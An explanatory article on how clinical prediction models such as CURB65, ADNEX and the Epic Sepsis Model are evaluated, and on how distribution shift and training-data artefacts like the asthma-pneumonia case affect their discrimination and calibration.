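# Robustness of clinical prediction models to distribution shift and training-data artefacts

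## What a clinical prediction model is and how it is judged

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns a patient's recorded characteristics, such as age, symptoms and blood results, into an estimated risk of a diagnosis or outcome. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a disease is present now, while prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event, such as death within 30 days. Researchers produce many models of both kinds. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, and notes that clinicians routinely use very few of them. Those few can still reach many patients. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI inside their electronic record system, up from 66% a year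 earlier, according to survey data analysed in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025).

A doctor can calculate the simplest models at the bedside. CURB65, a score for adults who caught pneumonia outside hospital, gives one point each for confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/litre, a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute, low blood pressure, and age 65 or over. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, still recommends it in *Pneumonia* (2025). It advises hospital doctors to combine the score with their own judgement to sort patients into low, moderate and high severity, which NICE expects will usually match the risk of death.

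The Epic Sepsis Model, by contrast, calculates its scores automatically. It belongs to Epic Systems, which sells record software to hospitals, and it estimates the risk of sepsis, a condition in which an infection leads to organ failure. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied four US health systems where the software gave every emergency and admitted patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

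That first version was a logistic regression, the traditional form for a model of a yes-or-no outcome. Write p for the patient's risk and x₁, x₂ and so on for the recorded characteristics. The model is then

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The left-hand side is the log-odds. The constant a sets the baseline, and each coefficient b gives the change in log-odds for one more unit of its characteristic. If x₁ is 1 for confused patients and 0 for everyone else, and b₁ is 0.69, then confusion doubles the odds, because e to the power 0.69 is about 2. Solving for the risk gives p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + …)). CURB65 is a similar model with rounded weights, which are the same for every item.

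Epic's second version replaces the single equation with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Blood pressure and age therefore no longer have a single coefficient each. The output is still a number meant to track risk, so the same tests apply.

### Testing on the same patients, and on others

Training a model means choosing its coefficients or trees so that the estimated risks fit what happened to the patients in the data, who are called the development population. Testing the model on those same patients overstates its performance. Collins and colleagues measured this effect using 20,207 patients from CRASH-2, a trial in people with traumatic injuries. They predicted death within 28 days from four real clinical predictors and ten columns of random noise. They assessed the models by AUC, which measures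 how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on all 20,207 patients had an AUC of 0.815. Models trained on small samples had AUCs from 0.7 to just under 1 on their own training patients, with an average well above 0.815.

The usual remedy is to test the model on patients held back from training. Researchers might train on a random 70% and test on the other 30%, or rotate the held-out part so that every patient serves once as a test case (cross-validation). Bootstrapping instead repeats the whole model-building procedure on resampled versions of the data, estimates how much performance is overstated on average, and subtracts that amount from the model's measured performance. Collins and colleagues prefer bootstrapping to a single random split, which wastes data when the sample is small and which researchers may be tempted to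 repeat until the result looks good. They also object to papers that call the two random parts "independent", because both come from the same source even though no patient appears in both.

That objection matters a lot for robustness. Held-out patients from the same source and period are in-distribution data, because the same clinicians saw them, the same laboratory processed their blood, and staff had the same habits about what to record. A good score on them is evidence that the model will work on similar patients, but it provides very little evidence about how the model will work on anyone else.

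External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place, and temporal validation tests it on later patients. The coefficients stay fixed in both. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) stress in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that refitting the model to the new data and seeing how the equation changes is a different exercise. Many statisticians also call validation on later patients "external", but separate names make it clear whether the place or the date has changed. These are the two tests that go outside the development population, though how far they go varies. A neighbouring hospital with similar patients is a much easier test than another country.

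Developers with data from many sites can partly test how well a model works at new sites before they finish it. The ISARIC group did this for a model of clinical deterioration in covid-19, using data from 74,944 patients in nine regions of the UK. They repeatedly built the model on eight regions and tested it on the ninth. The AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77, so a change of region does not always reduce performance. For the first Epic Sepsis Model, Epic had reported an AUC range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, but the 2026 *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found a pooled AUC of 0.65 in outside evaluations. Results varied so much between hospitals that the pooled figure is a poor guide to any particular one. Many models are never externally validated. In the 2025 review *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute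 kidney injury*, only a third of the studies of intensive-care models included an external validation.

### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above patients who do not. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the c statistic) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it.

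In a worked example, Riley and colleagues fitted a logistic model to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. They used data from 2,188 patients in the western United States, of whom 135 died, and tested the model on the other 38,642 patients in the same international trial. The AUC was 0.81, meaning that if one patient who died is paired with one who survived, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk in about 81% of pairs. What counts as a high AUC depends on the field. It might be 0.8 where strong predictors exist, but only 0.6 where prediction is hard.

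The AUC depends only on the order of a model's predictions. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in their 894 test patients. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the AUC, even though a woman with an obvious cancer would then appear to be safe.

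The AUC also does not show how many alarms will be false. In the sepsis study, Wong and colleagues set each site's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUC was 0.92, and 20% of flagged hospital visits involved sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was lower, at 0.85, but 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis, because sepsis was much more common there (6.4% of the visits analysed, against 1.8% at MetroHealth).

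### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. About 20% of patients given a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome. The most direct check is a calibration curve, which plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed proportion on the vertical axis. The curve of a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, and a curve below the diagonal means the predicted risks are too high.

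For the heart-attack model, the curve ran close to the diagonal up to a risk of about 15% and fell below it beyond 20%. Riley and colleagues draw a smooth line because the common shortcut, which sorts patients into ten equal groups and plots a point for each, would have hidden most of this miscalibration. Nine of the ten groups had predicted risks under 20%, and the tenth, which averaged about 40%, would have appeared as a single point.

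Two numbers summarise the curve. Both come from a second, very small logistic regression, fitted in the test patients, with the model's own log-odds as the only predictor:

log-odds of the observed outcome = α + β × (predicted log-odds)

The calibration slope is β, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The calibration intercept is the value of α when β is fixed at 1, and its ideal value is 0. The intercept is negative when the model overestimates risk on average and positive when it underestimates risk.

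Both the intercept and the slope are needed, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The heart-attack model's intercept was close to perfect at 0.02, but its slope was 0.72. If its predicted odds for two patients differed by a factor of ten, the fitted odds differed only about fivefold (10 to the power 0.72 is 5.2). ADNEX had the opposite problem in its test patients. Its slope was a respectable 0.93, but its intercept was 0.81, and there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

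### Why a model needs both

Doubling every patient's predicted odds in a perfectly calibrated model adds log 2, about 0.69, to the constant a in the logistic formula. The patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUC does not change. A patient whose true risk is 12% has odds of 0.12 / 0.88 = 0.136. Doubling them gives 0.273, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 0.273 / 1.273, or about 21%. If doctors treat at 20% and above, she gets a treatment that her true risk does not justify, as does everyone else whose true risk is between about 11% and 20%. The calibration intercept falls from 0 to −0.69, which reveals the error, while the slope stays at 1.

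Something similar has happened with real models. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models that predict ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using data on 2 million UK patients. QRISK2 was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.771. A version of the American Framingham score overestimated risk but had a slightly higher AUC of 0.776, so anyone choosing on AUC would have picked it. At the customary 20% risk threshold, Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

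Good calibration is not useful without discrimination either. A model that gives every patient the average risk of the population is perfectly calibrated in that population, as judged by a calibration curve, but it has an AUC of 0.5 and cannot help anyone decide whom to treat.

### Net benefit

Since errors of either sort matter only through the decisions they change, statisticians also score the decisions directly. The usual measure is net benefit. Fix a decision threshold t, the risk at or above which the doctor acts. Among n patients, count the true positives (TP), who are above the threshold and have the outcome, and the false positives (FP), who are above it and do not. Then

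net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The weight t/(1 − t) comes from the threshold. For a patient whose risk is exactly t, treating and not treating should be equally good, so t times the benefit of treating a true case equals (1 − t) times the harm of treating someone needlessly. The harm is therefore t/(1 − t) times the benefit. A threshold of 10% implies that the benefit of treating one true case equals the harm of nine needless treatments.

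With ADNEX, clinicians often use 10% as the threshold for more extensive surgery. In the 894 test patients, this threshold gave 414 true positives and 164 false positives, so the net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9) = 0.44. Operating extensively on nobody would score 0, and operating extensively on all 894, of whom 434 had cancer, would score 0.43. The model is therefore only slightly better than operating extensively on everyone. Using it spared 296 women needless extensive surgery but missed 20 cancers. The 10% threshold treats one missed cancer as equal to nine needless extensive operations, so sparing 296 women is equivalent to finding about 33 cancers, which leaves a net gain equivalent to 13 cancers found.

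ADNEX had positive net benefit even though it considerably underestimated risk. The heart-attack model overestimated high risks, but it also had positive net benefit at every threshold below 44% because it was well calibrated in the range where doctors would be deciding. A miscalibrated model can therefore still be useful, depending on whether its errors move patients across the threshold. In the doubled-odds example, patients whose true risk is 12% are moved above a 20% threshold. At that threshold, four needless treatments cancel out the benefit of one true positive. Treating 100 of these patients gives 12 true positives and 88 false positives, and the false positives cancel out 22 true positives. The result is a net loss equivalent to 10 true positives, although the AUC is unchanged.

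### Artefacts and distribution shift

All these measures describe how a model performs in one set of patients. Good performance there can be a misleading guide to the next set because of distribution shift or training-data artefacts. An artefact is a pattern in the training data that comes from recording, measurement or treatment practice rather than the disease itself. For example, the first Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotics as a predictor, but doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Wong and colleagues suggest that this choice may partly explain the model's poor results elsewhere. Data from held-out patients at the same hospitals contain the same pattern, so testing the model on them cannot reveal the problem.

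Distribution shift is any difference between the development population and the patients on whom the model is used, whether in their characteristics, their outcomes or the relationship between the two. For example, as surgical technique improves, more patients survive their operations, so a model trained on older records overestimates the risk of death.

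## How a change of patients alters discrimination and calibration

Write X for the characteristics a model uses and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for patients who have it. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of characteristics and outcome occurs in a population. There are two ways to factor it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

The first equation multiplies the mix of patients, P(X), by the risk for patients with each set of characteristics, P(Y|X). The second multiplies the prevalence of the outcome, P(Y), by the distribution of characteristics among patients with and without the outcome, P(X|Y). Both equations hold in every population. They are useful because a new hospital can differ from the old one in one factor while sharing the other.

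In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training a model on younger patients and then using it on older ones. A 70-year-old has the same risk in both groups, but the second group has many more 70-year-olds.

In prevalence shift, which machine-learning researchers call label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. A disease might be twice as common at one hospital as at another but cause the same symptoms at both.

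Concept shift is a change in the relation between predictors and outcome, P(Y|X), so the same patient record no longer corresponds to the same risk. For example, if surgical technique improves after a model of death after an operation is developed, new patients will have a lower risk than earlier patients with identical records.

Real cases often don't fit a single definition. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) illustrates prevalence shift with a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Researchers developed the model in secondary care and tested it in primary care, where fewer patients have a clot. Its sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it flags) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it does not flag) were both lower in primary care. A change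 in prevalence alone cannot lower either, so P(X|Y) must have changed too.

### Prognosis and diagnosis

Calibration compares predicted risks with actual risks of the outcome Y for given patient characteristics X, so it depends on P(Y|X). The AUC compares patients who have the outcome with patients who do not, so it depends on P(X|Y) and not on the number of patients in each group. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) combines this observation with a causal argument to predict which of the two will stay the same when a model is applied to new patients.

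In prognosis, a patient's characteristics usually come before the outcome and help cause it, as age and cholesterol help cause a later heart attack. In diagnosis, the disease comes first and causes the findings. For example, a heart attack under way causes chest pain and an abnormal electrocardiogram.

Under the causal-inference assumption of independent causal mechanisms, the distribution of a cause can change without any change in how that cause produces its effects. A specialist sees more patients with high cholesterol than a general practitioner does, but a given cholesterol level does the same damage in both groups. Van Amsterdam therefore defines a shift in case mix (the distribution of patient characteristics and severity) as a shift in the distribution of the cause.

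In a prognostic model, the predictors (X) cause the outcome (Y). A change of patients then alters P(X) but not P(Y|X), so calibration should stay the same while the AUC changes. In a diagnostic model, the disease (Y) causes the findings used as predictors (X). Here P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not, so calibration should worsen but the AUC should stay the same.

One of his examples is a model that predicts the ten-year risk of cardiovascular events from age and diabetes. Suppose a diabetes clinic adopts it from general practice. Everyone at the clinic has diabetes, so that variable no longer distinguishes between patients, and the AUC falls. A 60-year-old with diabetes still has the risk the model predicts, provided the assumptions hold.

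Both results rest on demanding assumptions. The calibration result requires that P(Y|X) is the same in both populations and that the new patients' characteristics lie within the range of the development population. It also requires the model to predict the correct risk for every combination of characteristics, which is stricter than having a calibration curve on the diagonal. A model that gives everyone the population's average risk has a perfect curve where it was developed, but it will underestimate risk if the new patients are older and therefore at higher risk. The discrimination result requires that P(X|Y) is the same in both populations and that each contains some patients with the outcome and some without. Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same at every threshold, and so does the AUC.

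Van Amsterdam simulated both kinds of model in three settings. His parameters imply the following figures for a model that is exactly right in each setting:

| Setting | Prognosis: average risk | Prognosis: AUC | Diagnosis: prevalence | Diagnosis: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 9% | 0.70 | 20% | 0.76 |
| General practice | 33% | 0.65 | 33% | 0.76 |
| Hospital | 33% | 0.61 | 50% | 0.76 |

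The prognostic model from the screening setting stays calibrated in the other two settings, but the diagnostic model from the same setting does not. For example, the diagnostic model gives a 20% risk to a patient whose finding is equally common in people with and without the disease, but in the hospital that patient's true risk is 50%.

He also tested the theory on real models, using a published review of cardiovascular prediction. He kept only models with an AUC from both the original study and a later validation, which left 1,170 validations of 342 models. For each validation he calculated the relative change in the part of the AUC above 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as −20%. The theory implies that this change should vary more among prognostic models than among diagnostic models, and its variance was 8.2 times as large among prognostic models (95% confidence interval 3.41 to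 15.10).

This is fairly weak support. Only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, were diagnostic. The review contained no quantitative calibration results, which left the calibration half of the theory untested. Prognostic AUCs could also vary more for unrelated reasons, such as treatments that change during years of follow-up.

If the theory is roughly right, a validation study gives better evidence of robustness when either discrimination or calibration changes and the other stays stable than when both are stable. Van Amsterdam argues that when both are stable, the most likely explanation is that the two populations were too similar to test the model. The AUC of the ISARIC covid-19 model may therefore have been steady across UK regions partly because the regions had a similar range of patients.

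### A worked example of prevalence shift

Suppose a diagnostic model gives correct risks at a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease, and it gives one patient a risk of 50%. Her odds of having the disease were 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 before anyone looked at her findings and 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 afterwards. Dividing the second by the first gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which means that her findings are four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it.

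Now a patient with the same findings goes to a clinic where the prevalence is 5%. Under pure prevalence shift, P(X|Y) is the same, so the likelihood ratio is still 4. The starting odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053, and multiplying by 4 gives 0.21. The correct risk is 0.21 / 1.21, or about 17%, but the model still gives 50%.

Every patient's predicted odds should be divided by 4.75, because the starting odds are that much lower at the clinic. A predicted risk of 20% should be 5%, and one of 80% should be 46%. If doctors treat at a risk of 20% or more, everyone whose predicted risk is between 20% and about 54% gets a treatment that their true risk does not justify. As with the doubled odds earlier, the error appears only in the calibration intercept, which here is −log 4.75, or about −1.56.

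In principle, this is easy to fix by subtracting 1.56 from the constant in the logistic formula. But calculating this correction requires a good estimate of the prevalence among the clinic's patients, which Wan and colleagues point out is hard to get in practice.

### Why a narrower range of patients lowers the AUC

If a hospital ward admits only moderately ill patients, because the healthiest stay at home and the sickest go to intensive care, its patients will have similar risks. A model can then estimate each patient's risk perfectly and still have a poor AUC, because the patients who have the outcome were at little more risk than those who do not.

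The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Take two random patients with true risks p and q, where p is the larger. The chance that the first has the outcome and the second does not is p(1 − q), and a correct model ranks that pair the right way round. The chance of the reverse is q(1 − p), and the model ranks that pair wrongly. The difference between these chances is p − q. Averaging over all pairs gives

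AUC = 1/2 + D / (4π(1 − π))

where D is the average difference in risk between two random patients and π is the average risk. If everyone has the same risk, D is 0 and the AUC is 0.5. In van Amsterdam's simulation the average risk was one third in both general practice and the hospital, but D was 0.133 in general practice and 0.096 in the hospital, which is why the AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61.

*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) simulated the same effect with a single predictor. Cutting the predictor's standard deviation from 1 to 0.75 while keeping its true coefficient at 3 lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.88, although nothing was wrong with the model.

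The other simulation widened the predictor's standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 and weakened its true coefficient from 3 to 2. The AUC stayed at 0.92 because the wider spread exactly offset the weaker coefficient (2 × 1.5 = 3 × 1). But the model still used a coefficient of 3, so its predictions were too extreme, with a calibration slope of about 0.67. The AUC can therefore stay the same even when a model's predicted risks are no longer accurate.

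Nieboer and colleagues separate the two effects with the model-based c statistic. They simulate outcomes for the new patients from the model's predicted risks and calculate the AUC on those outcomes. This is the AUC to expect in these patients if the model is correct. With the narrower range it was about 0.89, close to the observed 0.88. With the weaker predictor it was 0.96, well above the observed 0.92, because the model's coefficient was wrong.

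They then applied this check to a model of death within six months of a traumatic brain injury. The model had an AUC of 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. Two of the lower AUCs were similar but had different explanations. In one study the AUC was 0.68 and the expected value was 0.69, so a narrower range of patients explains the fall. In another the AUC was 0.69, but the patients were more varied and the expected value was 0.74. Refitting the coefficients to those patients raised the AUC to 0.74, so the original coefficients explain the shortfall in that study.

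How widely patients vary can have a large effect on discrimination. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes an analysis of a coronary heart disease model across many studies, in which each five-year increase in the standard deviation of age was associated with an AUC about 0.05 higher. Many competing models differ by no more than that, so someone who compares AUCs from different populations can easily choose the wrong model.

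### Weighting patients by membership of the target population

Developers often have a large set of older or less relevant data (the source) and a smaller set that resembles the patients the model is meant for (the target). A model trained on all the data mostly fits the source, but training on the target alone wastes data. In *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) keep all the data but give less weight to source patients who do not resemble target patients.

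Weighting helps under covariate shift because real models are approximations. P(Y|X) is the same in both sets, so weighting would not help if the model had the right formula and unlimited data. But if risk rises slowly with age until 70 and steeply afterwards, a logistic model with one coefficient for age cannot fit both slopes, and it will fit best at the ages most common in the training data. Weighting improves the fit at the ages most common among the new patients.

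The method first fits a "membership model", a logistic regression that estimates from X whether a patient belongs to the target. With s source patients and n target patients, each source patient then gets the weight

w = min( P(target|X) / P(source|X) × s/n , 1 )

The factor s/n cancels out the source's larger size. If the source has 92,734 patients and the target 20,000, s/n is 4.64. A source patient with a 10% estimated probability of belonging to the target gets a weight of (0.1 / 0.9) × 4.64 = 0.52. At a probability of 30%, the formula gives 1.99, which the cap reduces to 1 so that no patient counts as more than one person. All target patients have a weight of 1. The prediction model is an ordinary logistic regression that multiplies each patient's contribution to the fit by their weight.

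Elayan and colleagues tried this on 166,394 Swedish heart-attack patients, of whom 351 had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of discharge. They created case-mix shifts by splitting the patients by age. When the source patients were aged 18 to 80 and the 20,000 target patients were aged 57 to 103, the weighted model had a calibration slope of 0.98 after correction for overfitting. This was better than the slope from training on all patients equally or on the target alone. They estimated that a model of this kind needs about 33,000 patients, so the target was too small by itself.

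The weighted model lost its advantage over the model trained on the target alone when there was enough target data. With 73,660 target patients, the target-only model had a calibration slope of 0.95, and the weighted model had 0.92. The advantage also disappeared when the source and target age ranges did not overlap. When all source patients were over 75 and all target patients were 75 or younger, the source weights were close to zero, so the weighted model was in effect the target-only model. Both had a slope of 0.77 with 20,000 target patients.

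Elayan and colleagues recommend using the method routinely because they expect no loss of performance. Their own result of 0.92 against 0.95 suggests there may be a small loss, and they used a single registry and did not test the method on patients from elsewhere. The method also needs data from the target population, a requirement that *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) notes for reweighting methods in general.

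Weighting fails most seriously when P(Y|X) has changed. It then gives more weight to the source patients who most resemble the target patients, and the model learns the wrong risk from them. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there give different readings from those at the first hospital for the same patient. Reweighting does not help, and the remedy is to calibrate the monitors.

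Researchers also use membership models in validation, weighting the new patients to resemble the development population. If performance is still poor after weighting, case mix is probably not the explanation. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, argue that a linear membership model misses complicated differences between populations. They instead use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct patient records and reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. They sort patients by reconstruction error so that they can test a model separately on familiar and unfamiliar patients. They applied this method to models that predict death after heart-valve implantation in the Netherlands. In some settings performance was poor overall but matched the internal results in certain subgroups, while in others it was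 acceptable overall despite being poor in particular subgroups.

### Where the scheme breaks

Omitted predictors are the most common problem. Suppose a model uses only age, and the risk at 60 is 20% for smokers and 10% for everyone else. The average risk at that age is 12% in a population where 20% of 60-year-olds smoke, and 15% in one where half of them do. P(Y|X) differs between the two populations because X leaves out smoking, even though smoking is equally harmful in both and the patients may have the same ages. A prognostic model can lose its calibration this way, and weighting by age will not restore it.

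Wan and colleagues compared people from the general population with patients whom doctors had referred to sleep clinics for suspected sleep apnoea. Matching the two groups on every measured characteristic did not make prediction equally good in both, because many of the reasons for referral are not in the data.

The way patients are selected into the data can also make them differ from the patients a model is used on. Hospital patients differ from the community by covariate shift if admission depends only on recorded characteristics, and by prevalence if it depends only on the disease. Usually admission depends on both. For example, if doctors admit everyone with a high fever but admit patients without fever only if they look gravely ill, having no fever becomes a sign of danger among admitted patients. A model trained on those patients would be badly wrong in general practice.

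The accuracy of a diagnostic test can also change with the severity of disease among the patients tested. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study comparing patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, its sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population they are 72% and 92%, because many people there have borderline illness. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, the chance that a patient with a positive result is infected is 78% using the study's figures and 50% using those for the general population. The 78% is wrong, even though it is based on the correct prevalence, because the likelihood ratio for a positive result has fallen from 32 to 9. The correction in the worked example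 above would therefore not be enough.

Real diagnostic data show the same thing. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which had a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a comparison of ovarian cancer models in which 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other centres. The AUCs were 0.90 to 0.95 at the oncology centres and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere, whereas under van Amsterdam's account they should have been equal. One possible reason is that oncology centres see more advanced cancers, which are easier to recognise.

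Many diagnostic models also mix causes with effects. Age can contribute to a disease and a blood result can be a consequence of it, so a model that uses both fits neither of the theory's two cases. *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* argues that including causes may help a diagnostic model's calibration carry over to new populations. Van Amsterdam suggests using only causes or only effects where possible, depending on whether calibration or discrimination matters more for the decision.

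Butler and colleagues think that several shifts usually occur at once in healthcare, and the evidence on prognostic models fits this. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) examined patients from different regions whose colorectal cancer had spread to the liver. Calibration got worse both when the distribution of prognostic factors differed and when the relation between those factors and the outcome differed. In the simple theory, only the second change affects calibration. Important determinants of survival in these patients go unmeasured, so a change in the recorded factors may well have come with a change in the unrecorded ones. According to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, an older coronary heart disease model is also miscalibrated, overestimating risk by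 amounts that vary substantially between settings.

The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why a prognostic model lost calibration than for guaranteeing that it will stay calibrated. If the model's calibration has changed, a different distribution of recorded characteristics can by itself explain the change only if the model was already wrong for some patients. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticises researchers for often failing to ask why calibration changed. For instance, when the Framingham heart-disease model overestimated risk for Japanese American and Hispanic men, researchers adjusted its predictions without discussing the cause.

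## How recording and treatment leave misleading patterns in training data

A model can do worse at a new hospital even when the patients there resemble the old ones, because some of the patterns it learned were specific to the old hospital. If patients with a certain entry in their record died less often, a model fits the training data better by using that entry, whether the entry reflects the disease or the habits of the staff. An entry that reflects staff habits also improves predictions for held-out patients from the same hospital, so a developer who compares two models on those patients will prefer the one that uses the artefact.

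Some patterns of this kind are harmless. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* that older adults have a higher risk of pneumonia in general, so a model that uses age may still work elsewhere. Patterns cause problems when they depend on local practice or would change once doctors acted on the model.

### Treatment that lowers the risk

The best-known case comes from a US project in the mid-1990s that aimed to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*). One of the project's methods, which learned readable if-then rules, produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have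 a lower risk of dying (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The project's logistic regression had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death, and the researchers assumed that its neural networks had too. The networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one of two datasets. The team still chose not to use them on patients, because nobody could inspect them for other misleading patterns like this one.

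That caution looks justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on the other dataset, which covers 14,199 patients. Asthma again appeared protective, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

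The usual reading is that the model made a mistake, and Caruana and colleagues themselves write that such models "incorrectly learn that asthma lowers risk". But the prediction was probably right about what happened to patients under usual care, which is

P(death | characteristics, usual care)

A doctor who is deciding whether to send a patient home needs a different quantity:

P(death | characteristics, treated at home)

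Suppose that 6% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they go straight to intensive care, and that 20% would die at home. The training data include only the patients who went to intensive care. A model that predicts 6% is therefore well calibrated, and it will usually rank held-out patients better than a model that predicts 20%. A manager could safely use the 6% figure to estimate next year's deaths, but it becomes dangerous if a doctor treats it as a reason to withhold the care that made the risk so low.

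This explanation is not certain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract on the American Association for the Advancement of Science website, says only that the patients "probably" went straight to hospital, or possibly to intensive care. It adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. If so, they may arrive less ill, and part of their lower risk would remain even if doctors treated them at home.

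The lower death rate among patients with asthma could also reflect which patients doctors admitted. The dataset has 14,199 patients, exactly the number of adult inpatients used to develop the score in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997), so it probably covers only people whom doctors had admitted. If doctors admitted patients with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, but sent other mild cases home, the admitted patients with asthma would be less ill on average and would die less often even without better treatment. Whichever explanation is right, data on inpatients alone cannot show that it is safe to send someone home.

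Cooper and colleagues used a different group of 2,287 patients, which included people treated at home. They trained 11 models on 1,601 of them, tested the models on the other 686, and concluded that even small gains in predictive performance are likely to improve care significantly. The asthma case shows why such gains don't always improve care. Doctors had chosen which patients went home, so the good outcomes of those patients are weak evidence of how the admitted patients would have done at home.

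### When the model changes the treatment

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model's AUC may not reveal harm caused by its use. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors begin to act on its predictions. Using such a model can still make outcomes worse for a group of patients.

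In one example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It decides to treat those with the longest predicted survival, using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit.

Suppose, for example, that half the patients have fast-growing tumours. When everyone gets radiotherapy, six-month survival is 60% for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for those with fast-growing ones, and the model's AUC is 0.60. The hospital then stops treating the fast-growing group, and their survival falls to 20%. Survival in the slow-growing group stays at 60%, because the treatment makes no difference to them. The AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

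Something like this could happen in practice. Doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

Under the simplifying assumptions of van Amsterdam and colleagues, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on who gets the treatment and on what doctors did before:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Practice before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
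|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treated nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treated everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treated nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treated everybody | Harm | Benefit |

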